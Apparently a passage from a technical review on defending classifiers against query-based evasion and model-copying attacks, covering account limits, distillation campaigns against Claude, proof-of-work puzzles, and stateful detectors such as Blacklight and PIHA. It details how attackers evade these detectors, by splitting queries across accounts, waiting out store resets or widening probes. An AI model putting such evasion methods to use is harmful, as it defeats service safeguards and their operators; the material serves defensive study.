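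The saving in flagged queries was far smaller in experiments than in theory. Debenedetti and colleagues adapted two existing theorems to get upper bounds on the number of flagged queries that OPT's and HopSkipJump's estimates need. OPT's bound is lower by a factor of d², where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet image, d² is about 20 billion. In their tests, the modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The ratio of two upper bounds need not be close to the ratio of the actual query counts.

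Salmani and colleagues sought a compromise that suits any penalty. If a flagged query counts as c ordinary ones, their search divides the line in the ratio 1 to c instead of in half, and tests the point nearer the allowed end. They also shift HopSkipJump's random checks slightly into the allowed region so that fewer are flagged. The rarer flagged answers then get more weight in the estimate. With c = 1,000, bisection's weighted query total was about 2.5 times that of their search. For the attacks as a whole, they report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods.

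Heavier penalties still raise the attacker's costs. Salmani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost of their search that grows in proportion to c/log(c + 1), where c is the penalty, so the bound grows only slightly more slowly than the penalty. But heavier penalties also affect honest users whose posts the classifier flags by mistake.

### How hard is it to get more accounts?

Researchers disagree about whether accounts are a serious expense for attackers. Feng and colleagues treat the cost of accounts as minimal and consider any defense that bans individual accounts trivial to break, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues assume that setting up accounts is the attacker's main cost.

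The best evidence on large account networks comes from distillation attacks, in which a developer trains an AI model on a stronger model's answers without permission from that model's owner. These attackers want to copy the model's abilities rather than get an input misclassified, but they have to get past the same kinds of limits and account checks. They are companies that want millions of long answers, so their budgets are a poor guide to what a lone spammer can afford.

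Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against its Claude models and attributes them to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Many of the accounts belonged to commercial services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned with new ones. Anthropic doesn't give a price per account, but the number of accounts shows that its checks were not a serious barrier.

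Anthropic attributed a later and larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story from September 2026. That is about 5,000 times as many queries as in the larger attack in the first table. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. If the accounts shared the work evenly, a daily limit of 1,000 per account would not have slowed them down.

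Account checks can still help by showing which accounts belong together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. If a service links 30 accounts and applies one limit to all of them, an attack they could otherwise finish in one day takes 30 days again. Attackers try to avoid being linked by varying the types of account they use, as Moonshot did, or by mixing their queries with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

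### Charging suspicious users more

A service can charge a user more when their queries look suspicious, rather than raising prices for everyone. It can also require computation instead of money, which is called proof of work. In 1993, Dwork and Naor proposed making email senders do a small computation for each message, which would add little work for ordinary people but a lot for bulk mailers.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to protect classifiers from being copied. Before a user can read an answer, the user's computer must find a string of characters that, when added to a text chosen by the service, gives a hash beginning with k zeros in binary. A hash is a scrambled summary of fixed length that nobody can predict without computing it. Finding the string takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional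 zero doubles the user's work. The service can check the string with one computation.

The service chooses k by estimating how much the user has learned. It trains many classifiers on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data, and the service adds a larger amount to the user's running total. It then compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

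The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The times cover all the queries in each row.

| User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 66% |
| Copier using unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 64% |
| Copier altering 150 real images | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 31% |
| Copier with many images of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 92% |
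| Copier using synthetic images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87% |

The puzzles slowed the attacker who used unrelated photographs by a factor of about 160. They hardly slowed the attacker who had suitable images, and that attacker also made the most accurate copy. Those queries look like an ordinary customer's, so the service has no reason to set harder puzzles for them.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test evasion attacks. The closest attacker they tested was a copier who starts from real images and alters them, as an evasion attacker does. Puzzles multiplied that copier's time by 1.3 on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on handwritten digits and 7.7 on photographs of house numbers. An evasion attack that stays close to the decision boundary might cause more disagreement among the voting classifiers and so take longer. Even so, the 23,921 seconds in the table are less than seven hours of computing,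 which an attacker could divide among several machines.

Fake accounts weaken the scheme further. When difficulty rises exponentially with an account's total, dividing the queries among several accounts makes the puzzles much easier. If the excess on one account leads to a puzzle of 20,000 seconds, spreading it evenly over ten accounts leads to ten puzzles of about 2.7 seconds each. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that fake accounts do not help the attacker, because each account must solve its own puzzles. They also suggest setting each query's puzzle difficulty without regard to the account's history, but they left this for later work.

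Some services now charge for failed attempts. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, October 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic set stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly tried to extract Claude's reasoning. On September 24, it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards blocked, provided the safeguard's false positive rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, up to 1,000 in every million ordinary requests could still be blocked and billed by mistake. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing the distillers' paid traffic.

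Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the amount of data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. That figure does not measure the effect of limits and charges alone, because Anthropic also restricted access to the model's reasoning and used classifiers to block attempts to extract it.

US government advice likewise combines limits with monitoring. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. With a flat-rate subscription, each extra query is free up to the limit, and the agencies found that distillers bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them. The agencies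 also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because distillers spread their queries over all three.

The advice is about copying, but the same checks would catch a careless evasion attacker. Someone who sends 30,000 queries in a day through 30 new accounts reaches the limit of 1,000 on every account. With 300 accounts, each would send only 100 queries and look like a light user.

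## How does a service recognise an attack from a sequence of queries?

A service that only counts queries can miss an attacker who uses many accounts. A stateful detector instead looks for queries that are near-copies of one another, because most of an attacker's queries are and ordinary queries rarely are. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference for eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The average ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two random ordinary photographs.

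### The path of a query

Feng and colleagues describe the parts that most stateful detectors share. When an image arrives, a feature extractor reduces it to a compact summary. A similarity procedure then measures the distance from this summary to the closest one or few in the query store, which holds summaries of past queries. The detector also adds the new summary to the store. If the distance is above a threshold, the service passes the original image to the classifier and returns an answer to the user. A distance below the threshold is called a collision, and the service responds by either rejecting the query or banning the account.

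Suppose an attacker is bisecting the line between a photograph and an image that fools the classifier. The first few midpoints look quite different from each other, so the service answers them. The tenth differs from the ninth by only about a thousandth of the line's length, so their summaries are almost the same. If the detector compares each query with its closest match, the tenth query collides with the ninth and the service refuses to answer. The attacker then knows roughly where the boundary is, but not precisely enough to estimate a direction there.

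### Fifty neighbors and a canceled account

Chen and colleagues built the first stateful detector for evasion attacks. Its forerunner, PRADA, looks for attempts to copy a model by checking whether the distances between a user's queries follow a bell curve.

Chen and colleagues' detector compares images using a similarity encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into 256 numbers. They chose not to compare raw pixels because a harmless change can create a large distance between the pixels of two images. For example, adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it only slightly but shifts it by an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. Comparing pixels would also mean storing full copies of customers' images, which takes up space and puts customers' privacy at risk.

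They trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of an image and an altered copy, made by adding noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, or changing the brightness or contrast. Other pairs consisted of two different images. Training minimized

L = ‖e₁ − e₁′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₂ − e₃‖²)

where e₁ and e₁′ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, e₂ and e₃ are the encodings of two different images, and m is a margin, set to √10. The first term pulls altered copies together. The second pushes different images apart until they are at least m from each other, after which it is zero.

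For each new query, the detector calculates the mean distance to the 50 nearest queries from the same user and flags the query if that mean falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 of its 50,000 images, if someone submitted all of it. Averaging over more neighbors allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to keep queries further apart. The threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbors and slowly after that. But the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored as many queries as it averages over.

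In an unmodified attack, the distances between queries fall far below the threshold. If the detector used plain pixel distance, the same rule would set the threshold at 5.07, while the copies that the label-only version of NES sends are on average 0.032 from the image it is testing. The encoder matters more against query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query, for example by rotating or brightening the image.

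After detecting an attack, the service cancels the account and clears that user's stored queries. If the ban is immediate, the attacker can see which query set off the detector and learn something about how the secret encoder works. To hide this, the service can delay the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest cancelling accounts only at certain query counts, starting at 55, with each count 10% higher than the last. The delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries before the ban.

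### A cap on similar queries

Chen and colleagues tested two unmodified, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Both used only the classifier's predicted labels and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05. Both always succeeded but set off the detector many times.

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries divided by 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 |
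| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 289 |

The last two columns agree to within one detection. After each detection the store is empty, so the detector needs 50 new queries before it can check the 51st. It can therefore flag at most one query in every 51, and against these attacks it did so almost every time. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the general limit. With k neighbors, Q queries produce at most Q/(k + 1) detections, rounded down, so ten queries with three neighbors produce at most two.

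If an attack's queries fall under the threshold, the number of detections therefore depends only on the attack's length. In effect, the detector caps each account at about 50 similar queries. With accounts at $5 and queries at $1.50 per thousand, as in the earlier example, Boundary Attack would need $1,440 worth of accounts but only $22 in query fees. An ordinary rate limit of 50 queries per account would cost the attacker as much, but it would also make the service useless to most customers. Under the detector's cap, a shop can still label 100,000 product photographs if they are different enough from each other.

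An attack that needs 50 queries or fewer never sets off the detector. DPAttack's median on an undefended ImageNet classifier was 39.

In a longer attack, the attacker can also avoid detection by switching to a new account after every 50 queries. Boundary Attack would require about 295 accounts, roughly as many as the attacker would lose if caught. But the attacker keeps these accounts and can reuse them once the service has deleted the old queries.

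Chen and colleagues considered storing past queries either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number. If the service keeps them for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account has to wait that long each time a detection is about to occur. By their method of calculation, Boundary Attack's 288 detections would mean more than three years of waiting. If the service keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can avoid waiting by sending 10,000 unrelated images to push out the old queries. Doing this 288 times takes 2.9 million queries and costs about $4,300.

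Storing query encodings costs the service very little. Each one takes up 512 bytes, so a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at 14 cents a month.

### Why keep one store for all users?

Li and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who opened a new account after every ban. It flagged only 1.0 to 2.1% of their queries, and the attacks succeeded as often as without the detector. In one run, the service answered 322 queries and rejected six. PRADA did no better, because it needed 111 to 115 queries to flag each account.

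Both detectors compare a query only with others from the same account, so each new account starts with an empty store of past queries. If the service keeps one store for all accounts, a query from a new account still matches the attacker's earlier ones, whichever account sent them. Dividing an attack among a thousand accounts then gains the attacker nothing, and the service doesn't have to find out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

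A shared store calls for a different response to collisions, because when two users' queries collide, the service cannot tell which of them is attacking, or whether either is. Two customers may have uploaded the same picture. Banning the second would be harsh, so Blacklight only rejects the query. The attacker learns nothing about the classifier from a rejected query, only that it was too similar to an earlier one. But the attacker can keep sending queries, so rejection protects the classifier only if the detector catches nearly all of the useful ones.

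Searching a shared store also has to be fast. Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single store for Chen and colleagues' detector, and checking each new query then took 12 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classification itself. The time grew in proportion to the number of stored queries because the detector had to measure the distance to each one. An index for approximate nearest-neighbor search would probably make checking much faster, but Blacklight doesn't compute distances.

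### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. Each value x, on a scale of 0 to 255, becomes

⌊ ((x + s) mod 255) / q ⌋

where s is a secret random number chosen for that position in the image, q is the step size, normally 50, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. This puts every value into one of six bins. The secret numbers shift the edges of the bins, so an attacker does not know which changes will move a value into another bin.

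Blacklight then lays out the rounded values in one long row and slides a 20-value window along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight hashes each window together with a second secret, using SHA-3, a standard cryptographic function. Identical windows get the same hash, but changing even one value in a window produces an unrelated hash.

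Finally, Blacklight keeps only the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint. Since the hashes are effectively random numbers, this amounts to picking 50 windows at random. But near-copies of an image share most of their windows, so they also share most of their 50 largest hashes. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query.

Blacklight finds matches by looking up each of the 50 hashes in a table that lists the earlier queries containing it, then counting how often each earlier query comes up. This takes about the same time however many queries are stored.

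Two images can differ by very little and still escape. An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) contains a proof that if D of an image's N hashes differ from those of another image, the chance of a match is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed from k = T + 1 to S

where S is the number of hashes in a fingerprint, T is the number that two images may share without a match, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of drawing more than T shared hashes when picking S at random from N. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the actual rate was close to this bound.

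The table applies the bound to a CIFAR-10 image in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. For each brightness level of change, a value has about a 2.4% chance of moving into another bin. A window keeps its hash only if all 20 of its values stay in their bins.

| Change to every value, in brightness levels | Windows unchanged | Chance of a match, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
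| 1 | 62% | 95% |
| 2 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 23% | About 0.001% |

With its usual settings, NES makes disturbed copies that differ from each other by roughly the amount in the first row, so Blacklight catches them. Most people can't see a difference of two or three levels, but it usually avoids a match if it affects the whole image. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use windows of 50 values, which are even more sensitive. A change of one level across the whole image leaves only 30% of these windows intact.

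A change confined to one area has much less effect, however much the pixels there change. Repainting a 10-by-10-pixel square in a CIFAR-10 image alters fewer than a third of the windows, so the two versions still match.

This sensitivity is deliberate. Photo services often use perceptual hashes, which are designed to recognize a picture after cropping or editing. Li and colleagues found that one of these, dHash, flagged more than 10% of ordinary Flickr photographs because it also matched different pictures of the same thing. Blacklight flagged less than 0.1% of ordinary images in each of the four collections used in the main tests. But some honest users do send near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which either kind of detector might flag.

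### What Blacklight detected

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran each attack 1,000 times (500 on ImageNet), allowing up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight detected every run before it finished. When it also rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded. Without Blacklight, six of the eight attacks succeeded on at least 93% of the ImageNet images.

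The table compares Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, against attackers who open a new account after each ban.

| Attack | Chen and colleagues: queries answered before first detection | Queries detected | Attack success rate | Blacklight: queries answered before first detection | Queries detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 52 | 1.8% | 97% | 2 | 98.3% | 0% |
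| NES, labels only | 52 | 1.3% | 85% | 2 | 98.7% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 52 | 1.7% | 100% | 7 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 54 | 1.0% | 86% | 25 | 64.4% | 0% |

Boundary Attack failed even though Blacklight missed more than a third of the attack's queries. The early steps are large enough for their queries to pass undetected. The attack probably fails because it needs small steps to finish, and the queries from those steps collide. When Li and colleagues raised the limit to a million queries, Blacklight detected 69.7% of the attack's queries, and the attack still never succeeded.

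The attackers in these runs kept sending the queries their method specified, even after hundreds of rejections. The zeros therefore show that existing attacks depend on near-copies, but not whether an attack could be redesigned to use fewer of them.

Li and colleagues also adapted Blacklight to text, which brings it closer to spam filtering. They replaced each word with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then rounded and hashed the numbers as before. In tests on film reviews, three attacks that had succeeded 86 to 100% of the time all failed, and Blacklight detected at least 99.7% of their queries. The false positive rate was 0.49%, higher than for images.

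The extra work for the service is modest. With a million queries in the store, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Nearly all of this time went into computing the hashes. A graphics processor cut it to 0.4 milliseconds, or 20 milliseconds for the larger ImageNet images. A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, about three times as much as one of Chen and colleagues' encodings. At 300 million images a day, Li and colleagues' figure for Facebook, one day's fingerprints would fill about 480 gigabytes.

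### Waiting for the store to empty

Because the store cannot grow forever, Li and colleagues assume that the service empties it every day or two. An attacker can exploit this by stopping at each rejection and continuing after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks on CIFAR-10, and the 2020 version of their paper reports how many resets each one needed.

| Attack | Average queries | Average resets | Time with daily resets |
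|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,125 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary Attack | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| NES, scores | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| NES, labels only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

The times are so long because most of the attacks made only about one query per reset. Once the store holds one image from the current stage of the attack, nearly everything the attacker wants to send next is too close to it. With a daily reset, these attacks therefore take about as many days as they need queries, much as they would under a rate limit of one query a day, and extra accounts make no difference.

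These figures depend on how many queries the attack needs. An attack that needed 39 queries and could send only one a day would finish in less than six weeks. The figures also depend on how often the service empties the store. If a busy service emptied it every hour, HopSkipJump would need about 45 days.

The wait also applies to each image separately. Queries about different photographs do not normally collide, so an attacker can work on a thousand at once and have them all ready after about three years, an average of nearly one a day. This would suit a patient attacker who wants a large supply, but not someone who needs to get a particular image past a filter this week.

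### Other features and other kinds of data

Later detectors mostly keep this structure and change one or two parts. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with a new perceptual hash. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the image to remove fine detail and converts it to a format that separates brightness from color. It then divides the image into blocks and hashes each block's local binary patterns, which record whether the pixels around a given point are brighter or darker than that point. PIHA treats two images as similar if their hashes differ in few positions. The patterns depend only on which pixels are brighter, so adding the same amount to every pixel hardly changes them, though it can change most of Blacklight's windows. Like Blacklight, PIHA keeps one store for all users and rejects queries that collide.

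*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* applies the idea to malware on internet-connected industrial devices. Its method, IIoT-SDA, arranges the bytes of a program in a grid so that a neural network can process them like an image. The encoder learns from similar and dissimilar pairs, as in Chen and colleagues' detector, but training uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Feng and colleagues report a detection rate of 93.1% over a wide range of adversarial examples.

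| Detector | Query store | Features | Comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One per account | Neural encoder | Mean distance to 50 nearest | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Shared | Hashed windows of pixels | Nearest match | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Shared | Perceptual hash | Nearest match | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | One per account | Neural encoder for programs | 11 nearest | Reject the query |

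IIoT-SDA keeps a separate store for each account and rejects queries without ever closing the account. This combination is weak if accounts are easy to get, because an attacker can get about 11 answers from each new one. It makes more sense where each account belongs to a known device or customer.

A detector can also look for queries near the decision boundary, where many attacks make most of their queries, instead of measuring similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* describes a method called boundary detection, which counts how many of an account's queries have almost equal probabilities for the top two classes. The service already computes these probabilities, so it does not need an encoder or a search through past queries.

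### Detecting adversarial reprogramming

The same detector can also catch attackers who aren't trying to get an image misclassified. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker makes someone else's classifier do a different job. For example, the attacker can surround a medical image with a frame of specially chosen pixels and send it to a service that labels everyday objects. If the service answers "goldfish" or "white shark", the attacker reads the answer as a particular type of skin lesion. The same frame has to work for every medical image, and to find it through queries, the attacker has to send many slightly different versions.

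Zheng and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' design against this attack, again with 50 neighbors and a threshold set for 0.1% false positives. The attacks used between 43,680 and 134,400 queries, and the detector flagged them 779 to 2,266 times, or 83 to 97% of the maximum possible. It worked even though its encoder correctly judged whether two images belonged to the same class only about 63% of the time, because near-copies are much closer together than ordinary images.

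The attacker can send fewer queries by first working out the frame on a surrogate model and then adjusting it on the real service. In one test with skin images, this cut the queries from 51,480 to 4,680 and the detections from 980 to 78, while the reprogrammed classifier was only one percentage point less accurate. The detector still made 85% of the maximum possible number of detections, down from 97%, so the attacker needed fewer accounts almost entirely because it sent fewer queries.

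## How much detection can a service buy before it flags ordinary users?

A stateful detector that flags only a few ordinary queries in a thousand can still raise thousands of false alarms a day. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on about a million small photographs and found a false positive rate of 0.2% at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.9% at a threshold of 0.7. At those rates, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would have 2,000 or 9,000 false alarms daily.

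The threshold is the largest share of hashes that can differ between two fingerprints that still match. At 0.5, two images match if they share about 25 of their 50 hashes, and at 0.7 if they share about 15. Li and colleagues measured similar rates for these settings on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table uses their formula for the chance of a match and assumes that the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount.

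| Hashes two images must share | False positive rate, Feng and colleagues | False alarms per million queries | False positive rate, Li and colleagues | Change at which about half of near-copies escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 of 50 | 0.2% | 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 1.4 brightness levels |
| More than 15 of 50 | 0.9% | 9,000 | 0.74% | 2.4 brightness levels |

By this calculation, the second setting produces more than four times as many false alarms as the first and forces the attacker to change each pixel value by one more brightness level. Whether it is worth the extra false alarms depends on the attack. With the usual limit on changes to the image, Blacklight detected every attack in Li and colleagues' tests at the first setting, so the second could not improve detection. When they let attackers change the image four times as much, the second setting raised the share of Boundary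 Attack runs detected from 40% to 95%, but the share for HopSkipJump stayed at 40%.

How many alarms are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If a share a of all queries belongs to attacks, and the detector flags a share D of those and a share F of ordinary queries, then the share of correct alarms is

a·D / (a·D + (1 − a)·F)

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tested Blacklight on streams in which 1% of queries came from an attack. Against HopSkipJump on ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 95% of the attack queries and 0.14% of the ordinary ones, so 87% of its alarms were correct. Against Boundary Attack, it flagged the same share of ordinary queries but only 3% of the attack queries, so 18% of its alarms were correct.

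Attacks may be very rare. Suppose a service receives 100 attack queries a day among a million ordinary ones. A detector that catches 95% of attack queries at a false positive rate of 0.2% would raise 95 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

An honest user loses one answer when Blacklight raises a false alarm, but loses the whole account when the detector of Chen and colleagues does. With that detector, even a false positive rate of 0.1% is a serious risk for a customer who sends thousands of images.

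### A toy model of the trade-off

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues looked for a mathematical limit on how many attack queries a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. They began with a toy model in which the detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query.

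In this model, each ordinary image x has its own nearby whole-number point p, and x normally rounds to p. Hooda and colleagues count any other outcome as a false positive, because x may then round to another image's point. The probability that x rounds to p is therefore 1 − α, where α is the false positive rate.

The attacker adds Gaussian noise to x, as NES does when it estimates a direction. The noise has a standard deviation of β, measured in units of the width of a rounding bin. A value that starts in the center of its bin stays there if the noise moves it by less than 0.5, which has probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All d values stay in their bins with probability (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d. If even one leaves, the query no longer matches and the attacker escapes. Values that start off-center are more likely to leave, so the central case gives the detector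 its best chance. This leads to the bound

detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] · (1 − α)

The published theorem has (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d in place of the square bracket. That is the probability that every value leaves its bin, although only one needs to. The published bound is still true but far too loose to be useful. The table compares the two bounds for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) at a false positive rate of 0.2%.

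| Noise β, in bin widths | Corrected upper bound on detection | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.12 | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.13 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.14 | 34% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.15 | 7% | Nearly 100% |

The published bound stays near 100% until the noise reaches hundreds of bin widths. With bins 50 brightness levels wide, like most of Blacklight's, the corrected bound falls from almost 100% to 7% as the noise grows from 5 levels to 7.5. It falls so steeply because each of the 3,072 values has its own chance of breaking the match. Blacklight starts to miss near-copies at even smaller changes, although it accepts partial matches, because its pixel values can start anywhere in their bins.

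The false positive rate has little effect on the corrected bound. Raising it from 0.2% to 0.9% raises the bound by at most 0.7 percentage points. This is partly because the model fixes the width of the bins. In practice, a service can catch more attack queries by making the bins wider or accepting weaker matches, but more ordinary images then match each other. The toy model leaves out this effect because it gives each ordinary image its own point.

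### The general theorem

Hooda and colleagues then proved a bound for a broad class of feature extractors. The detector flags a query if its features are within a distance τ of those of a stored query. The theorem assumes that the distance between the features of two images is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves. The bound can be written as

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α) )

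where ‖δ‖ is the length of the attacker's noise, M is the average distance between two ordinary images, and P stands for probability.

The proof has two steps. First, the detector can catch a noisy copy only if the size of the noise is at most τ/K_L, because larger noise always moves the features by more than τ. Second, the detector flags every pair of ordinary images closer together than τ/K_U, which would be most pairs if τ were very large, so a given false positive rate limits τ.

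In an image with thousands of values, the length of the noise is almost always close to β√d, so the bound is near 100% if β√d is below the limit in the formula and near zero if it is well above. Even if the extractor preserves distances exactly (K_U = K_L), the bound limits detection only once the noise is about as long as the average distance between two ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were at least 20 times closer together than that, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that catches all of them.

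The theorem also defines the false positive rate, α, as the chance that two particular ordinary images match, whereas a service compares each query with everything in its store. If the store holds a million queries and matches are independent, flagging 0.2% of ordinary queries corresponds to a chance of about two in a billion for each pair. At such rates, 1 − α is practically 1 and has almost no effect on the bound.

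Matches between ordinary images are not independent, because some kinds of image match many others. Li and colleagues used longer windows for handwritten digits because those images have large black backgrounds. The lack of independence may be why the rate at the more sensitive setting was only slightly higher on a million photographs than in their CIFAR-10 tests, which used far fewer images.

Hooda and colleagues used the theorem to explain why PIHA detected more attack queries than Blacklight in one of their comparisons. They added noise to 10,000 images and compared how far the features moved with how far the images moved. This ratio varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger K_U/K_L and so a higher upper bound. But a higher upper bound permits better detection without guaranteeing it. The theorem also does not strictly apply to either detector, because different images can have identical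 hashes, which makes K_L zero and the bound infinitely loose.

### Wider probes escape but give worse directions

The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Hooda and colleagues measured the false positive rates of Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds, using a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection of small photographs from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. For PIHA on ImageNet, they tested 100,000 images and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added noise of several widths to 100 images.

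At every noise width, detecting more noisy copies meant flagging more ordinary images. With wider noise, the same detection rate came with more false positives. PIHA could detect more than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did badly on ImageNet once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels.

However, wider noise makes the attacker's gradient estimates less useful. Hooda and colleagues also estimated gradients with different noise widths and measured how much a step along each estimate increased the classifier's error. Steps along estimates made with wider noise increased it less, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that larger probes make attacks fail more often.

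Hooda and colleagues also offer a theorem for this effect, but it is not reliable. The theorem concerns the length of a list of k measured slopes, which is close to the length of the true gradient only when kβ² is near 1. With k = 50 probes and β = 0.01, kβ² is 0.005, and the list is typically about 7% as long as the gradient. The list's length also doesn't show whether the estimated direction is good.

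An attacker can widen the probes until they escape detection, so the experiment suggests judging a threshold by how wide they must be and how much that weakens the attack, rather than by the detection rate at one noise width. If probes that wide still give a usable direction, the threshold only slows the attack somewhat. If they don't, the service has stopped that method of estimating directions, though an attack that doesn't estimate directions may still work.

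A better feature extractor can improve the trade-off. *AdvQDet* (2024) applies Hooda and colleagues' reasoning to neural encoders, and argues that a stronger encoder can achieve a high detection rate and a low false positive rate because ordinary images are spread out while attack queries cluster. Running two detectors together is less attractive. Feng and colleagues point out that it raises the false positive rate, since either detector can raise a false alarm. If each detector flags 0.2% of a million ordinary queries a day, and they never flag the same ones, the service gets 4,000 false alarms a day.

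### When honest queries resemble each other

These false positive rates come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but real customers often send related ones. Thousands of people may upload the same popular picture. A service with a deterministic classifier can safely answer exact repeats, because an attacker learns nothing new from them. Resized or recompressed copies are harder to allow, because an attacker could disguise an attack query as such a copy.

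Video is a harder case. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries, including successive stills from a camera, first with its default settings and then with settings tuned for the best overall accuracy. The table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind Blacklight flagged.

| Sequence | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, tuned |
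|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged almost every sequence of camera stills. Tuning removed all the false alarms but also about half of the correct ones. A service that labels video would therefore need to do more than change the threshold. It could, for example, use the paper's own method, which also checks how the classifier's scores change over a sequence.

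The paper reports another "false positive rate" for Blacklight that averages 42% on ImageNet. This rate is the share of flagged queries that were not part of an attack, so it can't be compared with the 0.2% measured by Feng and colleagues.

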